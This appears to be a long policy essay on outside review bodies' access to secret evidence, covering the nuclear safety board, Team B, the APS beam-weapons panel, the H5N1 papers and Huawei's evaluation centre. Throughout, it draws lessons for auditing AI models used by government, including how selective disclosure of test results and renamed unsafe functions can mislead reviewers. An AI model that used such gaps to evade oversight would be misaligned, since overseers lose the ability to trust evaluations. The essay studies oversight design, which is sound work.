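The board can investigate, hold hearings and make formal recommendations, but it cannot shut down a plant or fine a contractor. The Secretary must state publicly whether the department accepts or rejects each recommendation. If the Secretary accepts one, the department must write a plan to carry it out.

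A simple calculation shows why a duty to answer can matter. Suppose the Secretary thinks a safety improvement is worth *b* and will cost *c*. If the advice is private, the Secretary will act on it when *b* is greater than *c*. If the Secretary has to refuse in public, the refusal has its own cost, *r*, in bad publicity and difficult questions from Congress. The Secretary will then accept when:

b + r > c

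For example, a Secretary who values an improvement at $30 million would privately refuse to spend $40 million on it, but would accept it if refusing publicly were as bad for the Secretary as losing another $15 million. The drawback is that this pressure could also lead the Secretary to accept a recommendation that really isn't worth the money. The law therefore requires the board to assess the risk and whether its proposals are technically and economically feasible.

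### Two recommendations

In 2019 the board made a recommendation about the tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen used in US warheads. The board was concerned that a severe accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could expose people working nearby to large doses of radiation. The department rejected the recommendation.

After the department rejected the recommendation, the board required it in October 2023 to report every year on its progress in upgrading the safety systems and completing the related analysis, which suggests that the department was doing some of the work anyway. The report for 2026 was due on 4 April but had not arrived by July, when the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress it was late. The recommendation therefore led to some continuing scrutiny, but the department had not promised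 to do what the board asked and, by July, had not provided an up-to-date account of what it had done instead.

A second recommendation, 2020-1, shows that a promise may not be enough either. The board found that the department's nuclear safety rules did not require enough to protect workers and the public consistently. The department wrote an implementation plan, but by January 2026 it had still not delivered the promised work, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Report to Congress*, and it delivered none of it in the next six months. By accepting a recommendation, the Secretary avoids the embarrassment of refusing it and can still put off most of the work. A duty to answer therefore needs to be paired with a duty to report on progress, and someone in Congress needs to read the reports.

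### Order 140.1

In May 2018 the Department of Energy issued Order 140.1, which sharply limited the board's access to the contractors who run the weapons sites, according to Defense Daily. The order also let the department decide what access was appropriate and withhold "deliberative" information, such as drafts of pending decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission had made a similar argument about its committee's letter in 1956.

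Congress used the defence act for fiscal year 2020 to reject the department's position. The act restricted the Secretary's grounds for refusing access and made clear that the board may see deliberative information but not publish it. This seems a good compromise, because officials can discuss a draft without the discussion becoming public, and the reviewers can still point out a mistake before it becomes a rule. GAO later found that even the older law had not restricted the board's access to such material. The department replaced the order, and in 2022, at Congress's direction, it signed an agreement with the board on how access would work.

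For a while the new rules seemed to succeed. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the department had not denied it any information in the previous six months. But the dispute returned on 10 March 2026, when two senior officials sent new instructions to the managers of the department's sites. In April the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) wrote to the Secretary that the instructions conflicted with the law:

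| Subject | Department's instructions | Board's reading of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that may be outside the board's authority | Provide nothing until headquarters and its lawyers have decided | The board judges what it needs |
| Draft safety rules | Do not provide them | The board may see them but not publish them |
| Information about nuclear weapons | Weapon safety is outside the board's functions | The board may have whatever its work on the sites requires |

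The department reasonably argues that some buildings at its sites are not defence nuclear facilities, and that the board may give advice but not direct operations. Its case on weapons is weaker, because the officials cited the clause that excludes weapon safety from the board's functions but left out the next sentence, which gives the board access to any weapons information it needs for its work.

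The instructions disrupted one of the board's reviews. Its staff were examining the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear weapons at Pantex, because stray electricity there could be extremely dangerous. They had asked for 33 documents. On 11 March the NNSA, which runs the plant, paused its cooperation while it considered whether the review was within the board's authority. In July the board reported that it had been unable to carry out the review.

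The board listed eight explicit denials of access in the first half of 2026 and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". In one case, the NNSA had approved permanent exemptions from basic safety requirements for two projects at Pantex, then refused to show the board the supporting technical reviews because they were for internal use.

The department can also defeat a request by not answering it. In December 2025 the board's staff were due to receive a list of the regulations that the department might allow to expire. The department never sent it, and in May 2026 it added expiry provisions to several of its regulations before the board could comment on the choice. A right of access for AI reviewers would need a deadline, especially since an agency might replace the model before answering.

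The board has responded mainly by writing to the Secretary and Congress. The letters have made the dispute public but had not restored full access at the Nevada site by late November, according to Neugeboren (2026), *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

### One member out of five

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board needs at least three members for a quorum. It had only two from January 2025, and only Patricia Lee remained after Thomas Summers's term ended that October (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). After a year without a quorum, the board loses the power to issue formal recommendations, which The Spokesman-Review expected to happen by January 2026. *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (nuclear-news, 2026), a campaign appeal, says the board still had only one member in August 2026.

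The board was therefore not working normally in 2026. Its engineers continued to inspect sites, and its staff could still require reports from the department because Summers had delegated some powers before leaving. But without a formal recommendation, the Secretary has nothing to accept or reject publicly, so *r* in the calculation above falls almost to zero.

The vacancies have also been used to justify denying the board access. In April, the board told the Secretary that some career officials were citing its lack of a quorum to explain the department's silence. The board said the law requires the department to cooperate with or without a quorum.

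Congress unintentionally made this problem worse. The same defence act that strengthened the board's access also stopped most members from staying on after their terms ended, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). Previously, members could serve until a successor arrived. Now a President can disable much of the board by failing to nominate replacements, whether deliberately or through delay.

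## Temporary panels given classified access

Outsiders who receive secret information to answer a single question usually have no statutory right to documents, and depend on what their hosts decide to show them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, by contrast, can cite a statute when the Department of Energy refuses it a document. Three American groups depended on their hosts in this way. In 1976 critics of US policy towards the Soviet Union reviewed the CIA's data on Soviet forces. In the mid-1980s physicists studied beam weapons for missile defence. In 2012 the government's biosecurity board, a permanent body that mostly dealt with open research, heard a secret briefing before advising whether to publish two papers on bird flu.

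### Team B

Every year in the 1970s the US intelligence agencies jointly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought these estimates played down the threat. Three of its members, including Edward Teller and John Foster (who later served on the Drell panel), examined one estimate, and in April 1976 the board proposed that outsiders analyse the same data. George Bush, the Director of Central Intelligence, agreed.

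Bush and the board set up three "B Teams", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). Two studied technical questions, Soviet missile accuracy and air defences. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the third, which studied Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". Members of the advisory board helped to choose the teams, and Pipes also did some recruiting. The CIA memo *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that he hoped to bring in Paul Nitze, a prominent critic of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow through arms agreements and trade.

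Team B did not pretend to be balanced. Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), explains that the organisers "deliberately selected" experienced analysts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. (The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025), which reprints excerpts with an admiring introduction, leaves that sentence out.)

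The team could use the agencies' secret data, but its members had at most twelve weeks to read the material and write a draft, which they admitted was not enough time. They wrote their section on Soviet anti-submarine warfare without the intelligence gathered since 1974, and the Navy strictly controlled much of the evidence on that subject.

Team B argued that the estimates relied too heavily on satellite pictures and intercepted signals, which show what weapons a country has but not why it wants them. The analysts had filled the gap by assuming Soviet leaders thought like Americans, an error the team called "mirror-imaging". The team thought Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might well expect to be strong enough within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

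Raymond Garthoff later compared the team's claims with what happened, in a chapter of an official history, the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*:

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers by early 1984 | Perhaps 500 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile long-range missile | The programme would "continue apace" | No deployment |
| SS-20 medium-range missile | The Soviet Union could convert it to long range, and would keep that option | No conversions |
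| Finding submarines without using sound | The Soviet Union might already have working systems | The threat did not arise |
| Military spending | The civilian economy would not restrain nuclear forces in the foreseeable future | Total spending grew by about 2% a year from 1976, and weapons purchases hardly grew |
| Civil defence | On current efforts, casualties could stay at an acceptable level; the Soviet goal was under 10 million | The CIA estimated 40 million immediate casualties even if people evacuated the cities and used shelters |

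The Backfire bomber mattered because the agencies disagreed about whether it could attack the United States. Team B said that refuelling in the air made its normal range "academic". It acknowledged contrary evidence, including the small Soviet tanker fleet and the lack of refuelling practice, but argued that the Soviet Union was building too many Backfires for targets in Europe and China alone. That argument depended partly on the forecast of 500 aircraft. The Soviet Union eventually used the bomber for the nearer targets, as the CIA had expected.

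The reasoning about submarines was worse. Given how much the Soviet Union had spent, the team found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand", and suggested that one might exist unseen. Let *D* mean that the system exists and *N* that analysts have seen no sign of it. By Bayes' rule:

P(D | N) / P(not D | N) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(N | D) / P(N | not D)]

The last fraction is the chance of seeing nothing if the system exists, divided by the chance of seeing nothing if it does not. A system that exists, however well hidden, is at least as likely to leave traces as one that does not, so the fraction cannot be more than 1. Heavy spending was a reason to start with a high probability that the system existed, but finding no system should have lowered that probability or left it unchanged.

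### Missile accuracy and the defenders' case

The Senate committee thought the technical teams had worked much better than Pipes's. They had a real exchange with the government's analysts and made a "constructive contribution". But Soviet archives opened after the Cold War suggest that the accuracy team was wrong as well.

Analysts measure missile accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports that US intelligence put this radius at about 470 metres for the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads. After the B Team's challenge, the estimates generally assumed about 400 metres. Soviet records give 650 to 700 metres, so the revision made the estimate less accurate. For the next versions of the missiles, US analysts estimated 220 to 280 metres, while the Soviet figure was about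 350 to 430 metres.

These differences look small, but they matter a great deal against an underground missile silo. If *L* is the distance within which a warhead destroys the silo and *C* is the accuracy radius, a standard approximation for the chance of success is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((L/C)²)

If *L* is 300 metres, a warhead with an accuracy of 250 metres has a 63% chance of destroying the silo, and one with an accuracy of 400 metres has a 32% chance. Americans who believed the lower figure for *C* had reason to fear a "window of vulnerability", in which a surprise attack could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely had the capability that US intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

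The B Team's influence on this is disputed. Garthoff attributes the later overestimates to Soviet tests in 1977 and 1978 that seemed to go better than expected, not to the team's arguments.

Team B's defenders have a good case that the estimates before 1976 were too low. The 1964 estimate forecast 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but the actual number was 1,371. New evidence had also just shown that the agencies had been underestimating Soviet military spending by about half. In separate views attached to the committee's report, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that the advisory board wanted to know why the estimates had been misleading, so it was reasonable to choose people who disagreed with those estimates. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedure without asking which side was right.

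Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, blamed American scientists for the original mistake. He said they assumed that deterrence was the only rational use for nuclear weapons and ignored Soviet military journals that discussed how to win a nuclear war. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an unsympathetic comment in the agency's files, called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but agreed that analysts put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives.

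Interviews with former Soviet officials partly support each side. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* summarises a study that found Soviet leaders had not ruled out striking first in a crisis, a possibility that US officials came to play down. But the study also found that the Soviet defence industry had driven much of the arms build-up, which led American analysts to exaggerate Soviet aggression.

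The team was therefore right that the estimates had been too low, but it expected them to stay too low when they were already too high. The CIA history shows that every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Critics who know an organisation's past mistakes can be slow to notice when it starts making the opposite ones.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted that outsiders should review the estimates but found that the choice of panel members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. The agencies had made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents, and someone leaked one-sided accounts to the press. Moynihan's defence of a one-sided team would be stronger if a second team had argued that the estimates were too alarming and someone neutral had judged between them. Garthoff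 thought the government had needed a more imaginative "Team C".

### The physicists' study of beam weapons

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, included work on lasers and particle beams that might destroy missiles in flight. Physicists disagreed sharply about whether these could work, and that November the council of the American Physical Society, their main professional body, authorised a study.

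The American Physical Society chose this panel itself, whereas government offices had been behind Team B, but it needed the Pentagon's help to see classified work. A senior Pentagon official endorsed an independent study in December 1983, and by June 1985 the missile defence programme's director, General James Abrahamson, had promised to cooperate. The co-chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on laser spectroscopy, and Kumar Patel, the inventor of the carbon dioxide laser. The panel received classified information and extensive help from government agencies, national laboratories and contractors, according to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*.

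The society wanted a report that all its members could read. A committee of other physicists reviewed a draft, and on 25 September 1986 the panel sent Abrahamson more than 800 pages that it believed contained no classified information. In December the missile defence office replied that roughly half was classified.

Just before Christmas the two sides went through the text paragraph by paragraph. Panel members then rewrote the disputed sections, often replacing secret material with their own calculations or with references to published work. In late January an official said the report would probably appear within a couple of weeks. Instead, lawyers and classification officers at the State Department, the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the three armed services had to read it.

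On 21 March 1987 Patel received a version with passages cut. The panel and its reviewers refused to accept it because they thought the missing passages were crucial. After negotiations the government restored some of them, and the society published the report on 23 April, almost seven months after submitting it. The government could delay and cut the report, but the panel had some bargaining power because the physicists could refuse to put their names to it, and a report that the society had publicly disowned would have been awkward for the programme.

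The main finding concerned brightness, which measures how much power a beam concentrates in a given direction. A beam of brightness *B* delivers an intensity of *B*/*R*² to a target at distance *R*. If destroying a missile takes an energy *F* on each unit of its surface, the beam must stay on it for a time:

t = F × R² / B

If a weapon needed one second to destroy a missile and could switch targets instantly, it could destroy 180 missiles during the three minutes that their engines burn. A weapon a hundredth as bright would need 100 seconds for each missile and could destroy only one. The excerpts published in The Scientist as *APS* state that the technologies had to improve by factors of 100 to more than a million to perform acceptably. The panel thought it would take at least a decade of intensive research just to learn enough to decide whether such weapons could be effective.

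Supporters of the programme attacked the report at once. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* (1987) complained that the study did not support its claims about timing or the vulnerability of defences in space, and that it drew conclusions about the whole programme although it covered only beam weapons. The last objection had some merit, because the missile defence office had shifted its short-term plans towards weapons that destroy missiles by hitting them while the panel was working. George Pake, who chaired the review committee, pointed out in a covering letter published by Physics Today that the panel had not been asked to study those weapons. The panel also had not judged how well the government was running its research, partly because of classification.

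In *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, Park (1987) treated the attacks as an attempt by the programme's promoters to discredit the study. The missile defence office (SDIO) was more restrained, and declared its support for "informed, vigorous debate" in *Selected Material Concerning Directed Energy Weapons*, a collection that included the report and the office's own views.

The panel's technical finding has held up. The government closed the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1993 without deploying a beam weapon. In February 2010 a laser aboard an American aircraft destroyed a short-range missile as it climbed, but the Pentagon ended the programme soon afterwards because the laser was too weak to work from a practical distance. These outcomes do not prove that the panel's estimates were right in detail, since politics and money also affected what the government built. But the gap between existing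 and required performance was so large that the panel did not need precise estimates. Even if the government had hidden a tenfold improvement from the physicists, the technology closest to success would still have needed another tenfold improvement.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found ways to make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass easily from person to person. Their papers might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but they might also help someone make one.

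The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints its members, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both projects, runs its office. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power over publication. In December 2011 its members unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. They judged that the benefits of publishing everything did not justify the risk of misuse, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

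In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting led 22 scientists and health officials to call for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look again. According to slides by Patterson (2012), the NIH official responsible for science policy, the authors had added data, and Fouchier's group had clarified that the virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. The board met in private on 29 and 30 March, and the intelligence agencies gave it a classified briefing. It now supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

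Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, had voted to publish only one of the papers. On 12 April he wrote to Amy Patterson that the meeting's agenda and speakers had favoured publication. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports his complaint that flu researchers with an interest in the outcome had dominated the meeting. He had suggested disinterested experts, but the organisers had not invited them. Some speakers argued that the papers would help people watch for dangerous strains, but no one who did that work on the front line was there to comment.

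Osterholm called the secret briefing "useless" and one of the least complete he had ever attended, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. It did not cover the risk that scientists would repeat the experiments without proper precautions, or that extremists would release the virus among pigs to disrupt farming. He also believed it had influenced many members. If three of the twelve who supported Fouchier's paper had voted the other way, the vote would have been a tie.

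Patterson replied on 25 April, denying that the NIH had designed the agenda to produce a particular result. She said that some of the complaints rested on misunderstandings and that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). His chance to comment is a fair answer to the complaint about the choice of speakers but a weaker one to the complaint about the briefing, because an agenda does not show what a secret briefing will leave out.

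The briefing may not have decided the matter. Kenneth Berns, another member, told *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that the board had also learned that redaction would not work, because there was no good international way to send the missing details to people who needed them. The first recommendation had assumed that someone would do this, but no agency was willing to.

Both papers appeared in full in 2012. There is no public record of anyone using them to cause harm, which is reassuring but does not show that the risk was small. If full publication created a 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of fourteen years without one would still be about 87%. The dispute over who should oversee such research continued, and Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, found no consensus two years later.

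### When the client selects the evidence

Osterholm's complaint raises a problem for any panel whose client decides which classified information it sees. Suppose an agency has run ten classified tests of an AI model. A panel thinks the model is equally likely to be reliable, in which case it passed nine tests, or unreliable, in which case it passed five. The panel sees three of the results, all passes.

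If the panel picked the three at random, the chance of seeing only passes is:

- for a reliable model, (9 × 8 × 7)/(10 × 9 × 8) = 70%
- for an unreliable model, (5 × 4 × 3)/(10 × 9 × 8) = 8.3%

The result is 8.4 times as likely if the model is reliable as if it isn't, so the panel can now be 89% confident that it is. But if the agency picked three passes to show, it could have done so whether or not the model was reliable, and the panel should still be only 50% confident. In that case, the three reports are accurate but provide no evidence about the model's reliability, however carefully the panel read them.

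This can happen even when the agency is honest. Somebody has to choose what a panel reads in two days or twelve weeks, and officials naturally choose the material they know best and find convincing. The panel can protect itself by asking for a list of all the existing material and choosing from it. If the agency insists on choosing, a panel that knows there were ten tests can still ask to see six passes, more than an unreliable model would have. Both methods fail if the agency leaves tests off the list.

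The three panels had other ways of coping. The physicists replaced secret evidence with calculations that outsiders could check. Team B disclosed that it lacked recent intelligence on submarines, which helped readers, but it should then have been more cautious about what the Soviet Union might have deployed. The biosecurity board could have delayed its vote until it had heard from people who would be responsible for preventing accidents. A panel can also decline to reach a conclusion, but an impatient client may then turn to another panel that is willing to reach one.

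Panel members have difficulty protesting afterwards. Osterholm could list the subjects that the briefing had omitted, but he could not discuss its contents in public, so outsiders could not judge whether he or the twelve members in the majority had understood it better. A developer's engineers would have an advantage on a panel about their own model because they would know what kinds of logs and test results a deployment normally produces, and could notice when an agency's file had none from the weeks when the model was behaving badly.

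## Reviews of private suppliers: the Huawei centre and the Cyber Safety Review Board

A government that relies on a private company's product usually has to get evidence of the product's flaws from the company. Britain and the United States tried different ways of getting it. In Britain, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei paid security-cleared staff to look for weaknesses in its equipment. In the United States, the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and industry experts, investigated serious cyber attacks using whatever evidence companies agreed to give it.

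### A laboratory that Huawei paid for

BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone and broadband network, told officials in 2003 that Huawei was interested in supplying a major upgrade. BT signed a contract with Huawei in 2005, but officials did not tell ministers until 2006. The worry was that the Chinese state might use weaknesses in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic. As more operators bought from Huawei, the government pressed the company to act, and in November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

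By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, all of whom needed Developed Vetting, the clearance held by the intelligence services, which typically took six months. They read Huawei's source code and tested its equipment on copies of the operators' networks. When they found a flaw, they normally told three parties at once: Huawei, which had to fix it; the operators, which knew where the equipment was installed and what protected it; and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which judged the risk to the country. A joint assessment of AI would need much the same flow of information. In rare cases of national significance, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while others protected the networks, as it did in 2019.

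Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee at first criticised the centre. Its report *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) records that members had assumed the centre was run by GCHQ, the intelligence agency to which the NCSC now belongs, but learned that Huawei employed its staff, then 22 people, and paid all its costs. Huawei began releasing all the code the centre needed only in March 2012, seven years after BT signed its contract. The committee called the arrangement "self-policing" and strongly recommended that GCHQ employ the staff.

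GCHQ replied that employees could influence Huawei's engineers more easily than outsiders could, and could see the company's internal database of known defects. The committee accepted that this might improve Huawei's engineering, but saw no extra protection against deliberately inserted weaknesses.

The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed the arrangement and sided with GCHQ. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a summary of the review, gives the practical reason that Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of its suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone outside the company. An AI developer may have similar obligations to the companies that supply its data and software, so an examiner on its payroll could see things that a government examiner could see only after long negotiations.

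Darroch recommended more supervision of the centre. GCHQ would lead the appointment of its senior staff, and from 2014 an oversight board would report each year to the National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC later chaired the board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if the members disagreed. By 2019 the members included three Huawei executives and the centre's managing director, alongside officials and representatives of BT and Vodafone.

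### What the auditors checked

Each year Ernst & Young sent a cleared team to check whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The British government paid for the audit. The auditors examined budgets, hiring, purchasing, the choice of products to test, Huawei's cooperation and the reporting of results, and they never found a major concern.

They did find smaller problems. Huawei was supposed to deliver source code within 30 days of a request and hardware within 12 weeks, but it was often late. In 2020 it missed the deadline for six of nine hardware requests, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). That December, Huawei's letter giving the centre's managing director authority over money and staff also expired, and Huawei was late in replacing it. The board was satisfied that the late deliveries had not affected the centre's work.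 Still, a company that controls deliveries and the director's authority can slow its examiners down without telling them what to write.

The independent audit was also narrow in scope. The auditors did not judge the quality of the testing, the competence of the staff or whether the overall arrangement was sensible, so a centre that followed every procedure but avoided addressing the worst problems could still have received a clean audit.

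The centre's findings are better evidence of its independence. In 2018 and 2019 its staff documented failings that embarrassed their employer around the world, and the board, including its Huawei members, agreed both reports unanimously. But all the failings concerned engineering quality. Nobody knows how the staff or the board would have handled evidence of deliberate sabotage, which was Parliament's concern.

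The NCSC had a conflict of interest too. It helped design the strategy for managing Huawei, it reviewed the centre's technical competence, and its head chaired the board that judged the results. When the centre found serious flaws, the NCSC described this as a sign that the model was "working properly". That is a reasonable interpretation, but the NCSC could also have called it a success if the centre had found no flaws.

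### Matching the inspected code to the code in use

A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, the string of ones and zeros that telecommunications equipment runs. An examiner who finds no flaws in the source code still learns little about a network if the binary running there was compiled from different code.

To close this gap, the centre tried to establish "binary equivalence". Its staff would compile the source code Huawei had given them, using the same tools and settings, and compare the result with the binary Huawei had released. Every difference had to be explainable, but harmless ones were allowed, since a compiler could insert something such as the date.

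The attempt went badly for years. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of the code. When it redelivered all the code in 2017, every new package contained more than before, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). Huawei also could not reliably produce the same binary twice from the same source. Its build computers still held leftovers from earlier jobs, and some of its compilers could give different results each time they ran.

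| Report | Board's overall judgement | Progress on matching the code |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Risks sufficiently mitigated | Huawei could not repeat its builds |
| 2018 | Limited assurance | One of four trial products could be rebuilt |
| 2019 | Limited assurance | No operator could use the rebuilt version; work on the other three was unfinished |
| 2020 | Limited assurance | The centre had matched eight builds |
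| 2021 | No overall improvement in quality | Eight builds met the NCSC's expectations during 2020 |

The Strategist, an Australian policy site, concluded that much of the centre's testing might be irrelevant to the products in use. That criticism is fair where the examiners found no flaw, since the code in use could still contain one. But they found the same careless habits in product after product, so the unseen code very likely had them too. They also examined some binaries directly, without relying on the source code.

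Part of this problem is much easier for AI. A model's weights are a large file, and a standard program can reduce any file to a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the file does. An agency can compare the fingerprint of the weights that testers examined with that of the weights on its own servers. It would not have to repeat the training, which is far harder than recompiling a program.

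But a matching fingerprint shows only that the weights are the same. The model's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, the tools and documents it can reach, and the filters around it, so testers would need to record and match those as well. This should be manageable for Claude on classified networks, where the weights stay fixed until a replacement arrives. It would be harder under OpenAI's agreement, which lets the company and its cleared staff keep updating the safeguards.

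Frequent updates cause a second problem. Suppose a developer releases a new version every *U* weeks, the agency installs it at once, and a review takes *T* weeks, where *T* is less than *U*. The share of time for which the agency is using a reviewed version is:

1 − T/U

If a new version came out every 12 weeks and each review took nine weeks, the agency would be using a reviewed model only a quarter of the time if it adopted each version on release. If it waited for each review to finish, its model would always be between nine and 21 weeks old. The NCSC aimed for the centre to evaluate each relevant product at least every two years, which would be far too slow for frontier models.

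Reviewers can save time by testing only what has changed, but this is risky because a fix can introduce new problems. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in some Huawei broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them but introduced another major problem, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Making different versions for different customers also adds to reviewers' work. Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Agencies that each ordered their own version of an AI model would create the same burden.

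### What the centre found

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) contains the most detailed evidence. The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. It also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The later version was supposed to include Huawei's improvements.

One test concerned OpenSSL, a widely used component that protects communications. A well-run product needs one up-to-date copy. The earlier version of Huawei's software had 70 full copies of four releases and 304 partial copies. The later version was better, with six full copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

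Another test covered functions that copy data in memory. Unsafe versions do not check that the data will fit, which can let an attacker take control of the machine, so Huawei required programmers to use safe ones. In software that handled messages from untrusted sources, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of these functions were still to unsafe versions. Some programmers had also redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one, and anyone who checked the code only for approved names would have thought it complied. The board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice". Reviewers who relied on an AI developer's checklist could be misled in the same way if they did not test what the model does.

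The NCSC concluded that Huawei's engineering and security had "serious and systematic defects". It did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them, but the defects could help any attacker who knew about them and could reach the equipment.

Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no "backdoors" (hidden ways in). This was an overstatement, because the NCSC had given its opinion only on the cause of the defects it knew of, and its staff had explained that they could not be confident the code they inspected was the code in use.

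The board could have warned of the problems earlier. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) concluded that the risks were sufficiently mitigated, and the board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) reached the same conclusion. Yet GCHQ had demanded since 2010 that Huawei keep proper control of its code and tools, and in 2016 the centre described many of the failings in a report that Huawei rejected. The examiners seem to have understood the problem about two years before the board lowered its overall judgement.

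Huawei promised in 2018 to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The centre's work led to repairs. Huawei had built many circuit boards around an old operating system whose normal support would end in 2020, years before operators planned to replace the equipment. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 52% of the affected boards, and another 23% had reached the end of their supported life. But the centre was still finding new issues, and the NCSC saw no overall improvement in quality that year.

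Neither the centre nor its board could keep bad equipment out of the networks. The board had no power over what operators bought, and one operator installed a text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation.

### What decided the ban

The timing suggests that these findings were not the reason Britain later banned Huawei. In January 2020, ten months after the most critical report, the government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35% of the outer part of the 5G network, though not its sensitive core. Ministers already knew about the poor engineering and thought they could manage the risk.

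In May the United States tightened its sanctions to stop Huawei from obtaining chips made with American technology. In July the NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or build new ones with almost no American tools, which the NCSC called "a truly Herculean task". The sanctions also covered the evaluation centre, because it was legally part of Huawei's British company. Huawei could no longer send it the affected equipment and designs, so the examiners could not have checked the new products.

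The government announced the ban on 14 July. Operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and had to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The UK Government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* gives the sanctions as the reason. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, described the decision as giving in to pressure from the United States and many Conservative members of Parliament. These explanations are compatible, since the sanctions were part of the American pressure.

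The centre's findings were a secondary factor in the decision. The NCSC wrote that Huawei's past software engineering gave it no confidence that the company could redesign its products safely. A supplier with a better record might have received more time. But the oversight board had no input into the decision, and a review by the centre could not have removed the sanctions.

In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company to escape the sanctions. That year a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products for the centre to examine. The board insisted that no contract should do this, but a commercial dispute can still change what reviewers examine when the supplier owns the laboratory.

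### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US Cyber Safety Review Board examined cyber incidents rather than products. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022 with 15 members. Robert Silvers, a senior official in the department, chaired it, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was his deputy. The other members came from agencies such as the NSA and the FBI, and from private companies. The board was partly modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, but unlike that body, it had no subpoena power to compel witnesses to give evidence.

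Its third and best-known inquiry concerned an attack on Microsoft. In May and June 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Their victims included Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

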